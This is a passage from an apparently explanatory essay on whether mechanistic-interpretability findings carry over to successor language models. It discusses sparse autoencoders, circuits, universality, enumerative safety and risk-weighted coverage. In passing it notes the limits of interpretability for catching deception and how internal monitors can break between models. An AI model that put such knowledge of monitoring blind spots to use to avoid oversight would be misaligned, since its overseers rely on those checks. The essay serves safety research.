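# New capabilities and the limits of carrying reverse engineering over to a successor model

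## What reverse engineering produces and what a successor model is

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and simply reading them does not explain how the model works. Reverse engineering a trained network, also called mechanistic interpretability, means working out from its internals which computations produce its behaviour. Many researchers do this for safety, hoping to catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

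Reverse engineering a model is slow, and developers replace their models often, so it matters whether an explanation of one model still holds for the next. Some researchers expect much of it to hold, because different networks seem to learn similar things. A pessimistic argument is that people already understand what the new model shares with the old one, and the danger lies in what is new. Judging between these views requires knowing what reverse engineers find and the different things "the next model" can mean.

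### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given text. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, with one activation.

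A model given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" must represent somewhere that the text is about Dallas to work out the answer, Austin. The simplest design would have a neuron that responds only to Dallas. Some networks contain neurons this specific, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that they seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers still disagree about how hard this makes them to interpret.

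Researchers therefore mostly look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If the Dallas feature has the direction $W_D$ and a "capital city" feature has the direction $W_C$, then a text that activates them with strengths $x_D$ and $x_C$ produces the activation vector $x_D W_D + x_C W_C$, plus contributions from everything else in the text.

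A list of 512 numbers has room for exactly 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The stored features interfere with one another, so when the Dallas feature is active, a few unrelated features look faintly active too. If most features are rarely active, they seldom overlap and there is little interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small artificial network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

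If features do overlap in this way, reading them requires a tool that pulls them apart. The common choice is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. The list is its dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe, the autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

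$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c .$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is one dictionary entry, $c$ holds the strength of each entry, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises a large total of strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On the Dallas prompt, a good dictionary would turn hundreds of unreadable numbers into a short list such as "Dallas", "state" and "capital".

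Rewriting a model's activations with an autoencoder loses information. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open research model, with their autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### Circuits, and what counts as a finding

A list of features shows what a model represents, but not how the model uses it. To learn that, researchers need circuits, which are sets of connected features, neurons or attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that together carry out one computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Dallas prompt, traces the answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30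 million features. In their diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that the researchers named "say a capital". Both paths lead to features that push the model to output "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that bypasses this two-step route.

The value of such a diagram depends on the evidence for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Some results are better supported than others.

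The weakest product of reverse engineering is a label. A researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a label is only a hypothesis, since the same procedure produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrary, meaningless directions. Labels also tend to be too coarse. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, but other features covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

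A feature's location, meaning its direction, its layer and its connections to earlier and later features, is more useful because it gives other researchers something to measure. The location is also specific to one network, which matters once there is a successor model.

The strongest result is a causal test, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes the effect. Ablation removes a feature. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe feature, it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, so the feature apparently served to predict possessives and contractions such as "let's". Steering adds or amplifies a feature, and patching replaces its value with the one it takes on a different input. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals.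 When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain without an intermediate step that represents the state.

Features can fail such tests. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) took prompts about Paris and set the supposed "country" features to their values for Tokyo, which should make the model place Paris in Japan. The open autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, struggled to match plain neurons on this test. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) grouped autoencoder features that are active together and found groups for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". Ablating these groups did change the model's answers.

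Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A typical finding is therefore a tested claim about some features on some inputs in one model.

### Three kinds of successor

"The next model" can mean at least three things, and an old finding fares differently in each.

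A successor model may be *the same weights trained further*, for example on conversations or programming tasks. Every layer and neuron is still there, so a location identified in the old model at least exists in the new one. But the old dictionary may lack features for the new behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of how models refuse harmful requests, in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly had no good feature for refusal, while dictionaries trained on chat text did.

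A successor model can be a similar design trained again from random weights, perhaps with more data or more layers. The new network may learn everything the old one learned, but nothing forces it to store any of that knowledge in the same place.

If the successor has a new architecture, its parts are different, so it may have nothing that corresponds to "layer 10" or to a given attention head. The tools may also need rebuilding, since sparse autoencoders do not transfer straightforwardly to every design.

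Version numbers do not reveal which of these a release is.

### Why internal coordinates do not line up

Retraining scrambles locations for a mathematical reason. Consider one layer that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Shuffle the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$, and undo the shuffle on the way out:

$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

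Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, can give every neuron a new number without changing the network's output for any input. A layer with a thousand neurons has $1000!$ equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights help determine which one training produces.

Directions in the residual stream can be changed in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible matrix to the word embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens, and the inverse matrix to the weights that read them leaves the model's behavior unchanged. To match two separately trained networks of the same design, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) estimates one rotation for the whole residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in every feed-forward layer, and a reordering of the attention heads in every layer.

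Two models can both represent Dallas and use that representation in the same way, even though the direction that means Dallas in the first has no particular meaning in the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that trained transformers (the standard language-model design) of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of their internal coordinates, and that a single batch of activations is enough to learn the rotation. Without a correction for the rotation, a feature detector or steering vector from one model works in another only to the extent that the rotation leaves its direction unchanged. The hypothesis also covers different points in a single training run, so even continued training can rotate the coordinates.

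This is encouraging for reusing old work, because a rotation is easy to undo. But the evidence comes from very small models, up to Pythia-70M. A rotation also requires the two models' residual streams to have the same width, and a larger successor's will often differ.

Two complications apply even to models of equal width. First, the coordinates are less arbitrary in practice than the mathematics suggests. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that some acquire special significance, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm. Second, aligning the coordinates does not establish whether the features match. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) notes that two dictionaries can also differ because of how their own training went, the order of the data, or feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace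 one broad one. A failed match may therefore mean a new concept or just a different dictionary.

### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious use for a dictionary of features is to prove that something is absent. Testing shows how a model behaved on the inputs it was tested on. Elhage and colleagues wanted a statement about all inputs, and thought a list of every feature in a network might let researchers begin to show that certain kinds of circuit exist nowhere in it. Cunningham and colleagues call this goal enumerative safety, and write that a complete list would help to guarantee that a model will not perform dangerous behaviours such as deception.

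Searching the list for "deception" would not be enough, because a model that represents the world has to represent lying, for example to follow a detective story. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest a subtler claim, that the deception features play no part in certain specified circuits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports features for deception and power-seeking in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, argues similarly that the existence of such features should not by itself change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. One has to study when the features are active and, ideally, which circuits they belong to.

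The plan depends on having a complete list of features, and current lists are far from complete. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to use dictionaries for a more modest task, detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompt, and reported a negative result. Chris Olah, one of the plan's originators, calls it a "vague, highly speculative idea" in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

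Developers train new models in order to add abilities. Even a perfect list of the old model's features and connections would therefore guarantee nothing about its successor unless someone could show that training had added no feature or connection that matters.

### Olah's 2021 prompt

*Interpretability*, Olah's topic prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains both the hope that old work will carry over and the worry that it will miss what matters. Olah was concerned about safety problems that nobody anticipates and so nobody tests for. Programmers catch such problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah wanted researchers to be able to read neural networks in the same way.

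Researchers were a long way from reverse engineering a whole language model. Olah estimated that the best-understood network was InceptionV1, an image classifier, and that researchers understood about 30 per cent of its neurons. The largest reverse-engineered circuit involved about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model has. At that pace, researchers would have no hope of reverse engineering each new model from scratch.

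Olah's answer was that the work accumulates. Features and circuits often recur across models (the hypothesis of universality), so each one researchers find "gives us a foothold into understanding future models". The prompt also proposes what Olah calls model diffing. When a programmer changes a large program, a reviewer reads only the diff, which lists the changed lines. Olah asked whether researchers could produce a diff of the mechanisms in two networks, "so that we only need to analyze that diff for safety problems". This would reduce the work only if somebody had already checked the unchanged part, and in 2021 nobody had done that for any network of practical interest.

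The worry appears one item earlier in the same list of suggestions. As models get larger, they improve suddenly at some tasks, such as arithmetic with numbers of a certain size. Olah warned that a jump like this might bring unexpected safety problems that the smaller model did not have. The suggested research questions are what happens inside the relevant circuits during such a jump, and whether researchers could detect one automatically without knowing beforehand which behaviour would change.

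## The argument and its four premises

The pessimistic argument combines Olah's hope with Olah's worry. It grants that old work gives researchers a foothold in a new model, but places that foothold in the part of the model that was never the main concern. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. What a successor model shares with its predecessor is the part that researchers already understand well.
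2. The successor's new capabilities rest on new mechanisms.
3. Most of the danger lies in the new capabilities.
4. Earlier analysis does not help with new mechanisms.

So earlier work carries over least where it matters most.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2, 3 and 4, which together imply that old analysis doesn't help with most of the danger. Premise 1 adds that researchers understand the shared part better than the new part. Without that difference, earlier work would be inadequate for both, and novelty would not be the problem.

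### Where the parts come from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so the numbered version is a reconstruction. The nearest published match to its conclusion is in Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026). They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families and compared the models' activations. Their similarity score is close to 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, whatever the rotation, and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. In each model, they found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

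Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models take in text should carry over between architectures. One example is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict whatever followed it. Findings about late reasoning circuits, which they consider most relevant to understanding behaviour, probably will not carry over.

That is close to "least where it matters most", but they divide early layers from late ones, and a circuit in a late layer can be an old one. They also compared models from different families, not a model with its successor, and did not try to carry any particular circuit from one model to another. The similarity score is an unreliable substitute for that test, because a high score does not show that two models have learned the same thing. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one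 another, while trained ones scored 0.612.

The individual premises have looser precedents. Premise 1 is the only one that nobody states outright, though Olah's plan to check only the diff relies on something like it. The wiki entry *Model Diffing* describes comparing a new model with a previously deployed one, which suggests another reason to skip the shared part. People have already been using that part for a while, whether or not anyone understands it.

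Tsvibt (2023) gives the most general statement of premise 2 in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, writing that creativity "implies an influx of novel elements". The essay is about any mind that keeps acquiring new ideas, and it offers no measurements of language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) come closest to premise 3 in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They want to find "unknown unknowns", meaning new tendencies that no existing test covers. But they and Olah say only that some of the danger might lie in what is new. The claim that most of it does comes from the reconstruction.

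The strongest defender of premise 4 is tsvibt, who compares the observer of such a mind to a layperson listening to set theorists. The layperson can tell that the mathematicians are reasoning but cannot follow them, and would not notice if they invented a powerful new way of thinking that appeared first in their set theory. The essay goes further than premise 4 by arguing that new structure can also make a correct understanding of the old structure wrong. For example, a piece of code behaves differently once someone rewrites a function it calls, even if nobody has touched the code.

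Two similar arguments are easy to confuse with this one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, which they expect may widen as models grow. That gap could widen even if new abilities were no more dangerous than old ones. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, an online essay, questions whether the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to remain relevant. It mainly concerns changes in architecture and surroundings, which could stop those techniques from working even if the successor had no new skills.

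The same facts about novelty can also support an optimistic conclusion. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that a new model may contain surprises, and infer that researchers should look at what changed. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once so that their features share one list. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering these features changed the models' behaviour as expected. Methods developed on earlier models thus helped them find something that only one of the models had, so they can accept premises 2 and 3 but reject premise 4, and therefore the conclusion.

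### A trivial reading and a substantive one

On one reading the argument is obviously true and not very interesting, because nobody can analyse a mechanism before it exists. On the day a developer releases a model, all its new mechanisms are unexamined, including any that only improve how it formats tables. The fact that a mechanism is unexamined therefore doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

The substantive reading claims that new mechanisms account for more of the risk than their number would suggest, and that knowing the old mechanisms leaves an investigator no better prepared for the new ones. Either claim could turn out to be false. It is easy to mistake the trivial reading for the substantive one. For example, nobody has examined how a model plans on its first day, but the claim that nothing learned about planning in earlier models applies to it needs evidence. What counts as evidence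 depends on what "new" and "help" mean.

### Four kinds of novelty

A successor can gain an ability in at least four ways, and only the first requires a part that the old model lacked.

The successor model may have a new component, meaning a feature, neuron or attention head that does a job nothing in the predecessor did. Olah pointed to features that appear only in especially large or sophisticated models and seem linked to new kinds of capability, such as the multimodal neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and their captions.

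A successor model may combine old components in a new way. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A successor that could also name the river running through that capital might need only one more link, from its "Austin" features to information about Austin that it already stored.

An old mechanism may have grown stronger, with the same components and connections working more reliably or on harder inputs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined Pythia models of four sizes and studied the attention heads that attend to the previous token. In the larger models, the strongest of these heads directed more of their attention to that token.

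Or the ability may be an old one that the predecessor already showed when well prompted and the successor shows without such prompting. The change may even lie outside the model, which can gain abilities even if its weights stay the same. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* describes a "scaffolding shift", in which the core design stays the same and new tools unlock latent abilities.

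Other ways of classifying novelty do not line up with this one. *The voyage of novelty* uses the word only for understanding that does not readily translate into anything the mind already has. That would exclude an old ability newly brought out, as well as many new combinations. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, an essay from January 2023, classifies novelty by how it fits into the mind that acquires it. A new idea may fit in beside existing ones, form a loosely connected subsystem, or sit outside like an attachment. It may also consist of many changes to existing parts that together form something coherent, as when a programmer refactors a whole program into a different style.

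That last possibility, which the essay calls diasystemic novelty, is difficult for reverse engineers. It most resembles a new combination, but there may be no single new link to find. Each feature might look almost unchanged while the system as a whole works differently. According to the essay, scaling up a faculty is not novelty in itself but often produces it, which also makes it harder to distinguish mechanisms that have merely grown from new ones.

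### Four things that can carry over

"Help" is as vague as "new". A finding about one model can offer four different things to a person studying the next.

A label, such as "Texas", carries over if the successor has a feature that fits the same description, though somebody still has to find it. A location may still be correct after continued training, but generally not after retraining from random weights. A hypothesis about what to look for carries over more easily. For example, the hypothesis that a model answering a two-step question represents the intermediate answer can guide the study of a model that shares no features with Haiku.

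Methods, such as training a dictionary or ablating a feature, are usually the most portable, but a method also works only under certain conditions. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* gives the example of Mamba, a language model design that lacks a transformer's explicit attention. Researchers showed that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to an implicit form of attention, but they still had to alter the transformer tools before using them. The essay also describes a hypothetical team with reliable detectors for goals inside a model. If someone connects the model to an external memory, some of what the detectors were picking up may move into that memory, where they cannot detect it.

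Trott's experiment separates some of these. Trott lists five respects in which two models might have "the same" circuit: what the parts do, where they sit, when they form in training, how they relate to other parts, and which region of weight space they occupy. The first is the minimum. Trott then took nine training runs for each of the four Pythia sizes, each from a different random start, and measured how strongly every head attended to the previous token at 16 points in training.

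In all four model sizes, heads that concentrated on the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens of text. Their positions varied much more. Even in the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A researcher with a new Pythia model would therefore know what to look for and roughly when it should appear, but not which head to examine. Trott deliberately chose a simple mechanism, for which generalising ought to be possible if it is possible anywhere, and measured only where these heads direct their attention, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

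With "help" divided this way, half of premise 4 is true by definition, because a component that did not exist before has no label or location in the old records. The other half could be wrong, since old hypotheses and methods may still help researchers study the component. The premise is weaker still for a new combination, because labels for the separate parts may still apply. For an old ability newly brought out, an existing explanation of the mechanism may hold in full, but researchers still need to explain why the model now uses it.

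### A hard case: from three digits to ten

Suppose, following Olah's arithmetic example, that an old model can add three-digit numbers and its successor can add ten-digit numbers. Does the successor add with a new mechanism?

In school addition, the digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ in column $i$, counted from the right, combine with the carry $c_i$ from the previous column:

$$s_i = (a_i+b_i+c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

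Carrying is difficult for a language model because it normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carries before it starts writing. In 4,999,999,999 + 5,000,000,001, a carry from the last column runs through all ten. If the final 1 were a 0, the answer would be 9,999,999,999 instead of 10,000,000,000.

All four kinds of novelty could produce the improvement. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, few enough that the old model might have memorised many of the answers. There are about $8.1\times10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so the successor might have acquired a new component that computes carries. If the old model already computed carries, the successor might repeat that step more times, which is a new combination. If the old circuit could already handle ten columns but often made mistakes, it may just have become more reliable.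 If the old model could add ten-digit numbers when a prompt told it to write out every column, the successor may only have learned to do that without the instruction.

A test score will not show which of these happened. A column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry only when its two digits sum to nine. With random digits, only about one column in ten does, so a carry rarely passes through several columns in a row. A model that checked only the two columns to the right, and assumed no carry when both summed to nine, would get about 96 per cent of random ten-digit sums right. Sums with long runs of columns that sum to nine would expose the shortcut.

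Examining the successor's internals gives a better test. A researcher who had found carry features in the old model could look for their counterparts in the successor and ablate them. If the carries then went wrong in both short and long sums, the new ability would depend at least partly on the old mechanism. If only the short sums failed, the successor would have a separate mechanism for long ones.

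Even then, the classification depends on how components are identified. Suppose the successor has copies of the carry step in several later layers. These are new components if judged by position, but old components in a longer chain if judged by the job they do, which is Trott's minimum standard. The second description is more useful for deciding what carries over, because an explanation of one carry step would then apply to all the copies, and only the links between them would need fresh study.

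Addition may also be an unusually favourable case. In three of the four subjects that Usama and Chang tested, models' activations were less alike on problems that most models solved than on those that most failed. School mathematics showed the reverse, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. They suggest that there are few correct algorithms for carrying and borrowing, so successful models end up with similar ones. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent validation. If it is right, a hypothesis drawn from an old model's addition circuit has a good chance of fitting a new model's, but that success would be a poor guide to commonsense reasoning, where many methods can produce an acceptable answer.

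### Risk-weighted coverage

The argument is about amounts, so it helps to put numbers on it. Coverage is the share of a model's mechanisms for which a tested explanation exists. Risk-weighted coverage counts each mechanism in proportion to the harm it could contribute to. If mechanism $i$ carries a share $r_i$ of the total risk, and researchers have explained a fraction $e_i$ of it, then for $N$ mechanisms

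$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i, \qquad \text{risk-weighted coverage} = \sum_i r_i e_i .$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. Nobody has counted the mechanisms in a large model or measured how much risk each one carries.

Suppose a successor has 100 mechanisms and shares 80 of them with its predecessor. If researchers have explained 60 per cent of the shared mechanisms and none of the 20 new ones, they have explained 48 in total, so coverage is 48 per cent.

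If the new mechanisms carry 70 per cent of the risk, the shared ones carry the other 30 per cent. If risk is spread evenly among the shared mechanisms, the 60 per cent of them that have been explained account for 18 per cent of the total risk. Risk-weighted coverage is therefore 18 per cent, although coverage by count is still 48 per cent. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Calculation | Risk-weighted coverage | Premise at issue |
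|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanisms carry 70% of the risk | 0.6 × 30 | 18% | All four hold, with premise 1 only at 60% |
| New mechanisms carry 20% of the risk | 0.6 × 80 | 48% | Premise 3 fails |
| New combinations carry 50 of the 70 points, and old labels half explain them | 18 + 0.5 × 50 | 43% | Premises 2 and 4 partly fail |
| New mechanisms carry 70% of the risk, but researchers have explained only 5% of the shared ones | 0.05 × 30 | 1.5% | Premise 1 fails |

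Premise 3 causes the drop in coverage from 48 to 18. When the 20 new mechanisms carry 20 per cent of the risk, weighting by risk leaves coverage unchanged. Coverage also depends heavily on the kind of novelty. It is 43 when new mechanisms still carry 70 per cent of the risk but most of that risk comes from rearrangements of familiar parts. Half an explanation of those rearrangements restores nearly all the lost coverage.

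The tiny total in the last row undermines premise 1, although it seems to support the pessimist. Combining that 5 per cent with new mechanisms that carry only 20 per cent of the risk leaves 96 of the 100 points unexplained, 76 of them in the old part of the model. Someone who followed the argument's advice and worried mainly about what was new would be focusing on the smaller part of the unexplained risk.

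The calculation also assumes that the explained mechanisms are as risky as the other shared ones, which is not one of the premises. If the explained mechanisms were mostly harmless and accounted for only 6 of the 30 points, the 18 per cent in the first row would fall to 6 per cent. The figure would also fall if old understanding went stale, as tsvibt worries. If the new mechanisms changed how a quarter of the 48 explained ones worked, only 36 explanations would still hold, and the 18 per cent would become 13.5 per cent.

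A partial explanation may also be worth much less than the share of the model it covers. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model. Both 18 and 48 per cent fall far short of that standard, and the difference between them matters only for more modest aims, such as deciding what to study next. A commenter on the same post doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of the small piece of a model it addresses. By that estimate, even the 60 per cent for shared mechanisms is generous.

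### Why researchers tend to explain what models share

There are good reasons to expect a mechanism that researchers have explained in one model to appear in the next. Researchers tend to study mechanisms that are frequent, simple and familiar to people, and each of these traits makes a mechanism more likely to recur.

Frequency matters because a dictionary is trained to reduce average error on ordinary text, and an entry for something common reduces that error more than an entry for something rare. Common features also provide more examples for labelling and more prompts for causal tests. According to one theory of sudden gains in ability, networks learn frequent skills first, so small and old models would have those skills as well as new ones.

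Tools for comparing models can add their own bias. In a standard crosscoder, an entry that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than an entry that helps with only one, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every crosscoder design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves some entries for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts, though usually with more false alarms.

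The difference also showed up in real models. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard crosscoder found one broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The modified version found several narrower pro-China features in Qwen and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. A researcher with only the standard tool would have concluded that the two models had more in common than they do.

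Researchers study simple mechanisms partly by choice. Olah recommended individual features and circuits as starter projects because their research risk is comparatively low, and Trott picked previous-token heads because they are simple and very likely useful to any language model. A mechanism that useful will probably also be in the successor model.

Familiarity matters because a label has to make sense to someone. tsvibt's layperson could apply the label "talking about sets" but could not label whatever the set theorists had just invented. Induction heads are a partial exception because, as Trott points out, researchers defined them by what they do with sequences of tokens rather than by an abstract human concept. Researchers can therefore sometimes identify unfamiliar mechanisms, at least simple ones. Safety researchers also pick some targets, such as features for deception and power-seeking,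 because they look dangerous, which works against the preference for easy cases.

All of this suggests that most of what researchers have explained is shared, but premise 1 is the converse, that they have explained most of what is shared. In the invented example, all 48 explained mechanisms are among the 80 shared ones, but the other 32 shared mechanisms are unexplained. How researchers choose what to study can't show how large the unexplained portion is in a real model. To find that out, someone has to measure how much two successive models have in common and how much of that has been explained.

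## How much successive models share, and how much of that is understood

Nobody seems to have measured both how much a pair of successive frontier models share and how much of that is understood. The evidence comes from small open-weight models, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters. Researchers have compared these models with retrained copies of themselves, with larger members of the same family and with models from other developers. Only a few comparisons are between one release of a model and the next.

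### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found a few simple features in several image classifiers. Units that respond to curves, for example, appeared in four networks of quite different design. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two units can be active on nearly the same pictures but detect different things. One might detect fur, for example, and the other dogs' bodies.

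If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new model's parts in it. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". *Zoom In* also allows for a middle case, in which only some lessons transfer. Later evidence favours the middle case, but how much transfers depends on what counts as "the same".

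### Function, algorithm and location

A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and researchers call the task indirect object identification. Two models that both answer "Mary" have the same function on this sentence, meaning they produce the same output from the same input.

Two models that complete the sentence correctly may still use different algorithms. One might find all the names, suppress the one that appears twice and copy the one that remains. Another might simply pick the second name, which works here but would fail if the sentence began "When Mary and John". Even models that use the same algorithm can run it in different attention heads or layers.

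Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) draw similar distinctions in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* between functional, algorithmic and implementation universality, the last meaning that individual components have the same specialised functions. They add representational universality, which means that two models contain the same information, regardless of how they use it.

For two circuits to count as the same, their parts must at minimum do the same job. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives a way to test this. Researchers can remove the circuit from each model and check whether behaviour changes in the same way. This test is stricter than checking whether the models give the same final answer.

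For premise 1, the level at which the two models are similar matters a great deal. An old explanation still applies to a successor that has the same algorithm in a new place, once someone finds the parts, but it may be wrong if the successor shares only the function.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization, because matches should be easiest to find between models with the same design and training data. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation that remained after a random rotation of the layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other models.

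Only 1.23 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, and 4.16 per cent in the smaller GPT-2. Those that passed usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, and one was active in medical text.

Because of superposition, two networks could share a feature without sharing a neuron, so the low percentages do not show that the models had little in common. The result is still an early sign that the parts that recur are also the parts people can interpret.

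The recurring neurons also seem to matter to the models' predictions. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing these neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, but they report that zeroing all the others changed very little. That would mean a model can lose about 94 per cent of its feed-forward neurons almost without harm, which is hard to believe, so the size of the difference between the two results needs checking.

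### Circuits within one family

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied whole circuits in the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. They tested each candidate set by replacing the activity on all other connections with activity from a misleading prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

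In Pythia-160M, the attention heads that performed particular tasks kept changing during training, but the model's performance stayed steady as they did. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday" lost that role, and a head six layers later took over.

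Tigges and colleagues reverse engineered the name circuit at the end of training to find out whether the algorithm had changed as well. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to avoid it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. They then measured how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The contributions were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, with no dramatic shifts. One small difference between sizes was that the larger models used a type of head for spotting duplicates that Pythia-160M did not.

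This is encouraging for anyone studying a successor made by training the same weights further. It also means that a monitor attached to one head could stop working even though the explanation it was based on was still correct.

The tasks were easy, though, because Tigges and colleagues had to choose ones that even small models could do. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, so even a familiar algorithm may have more parts to check.

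### Different designs and developers

A developer may also change the architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Both models were trained on the same dataset. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on every layer of each model, then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

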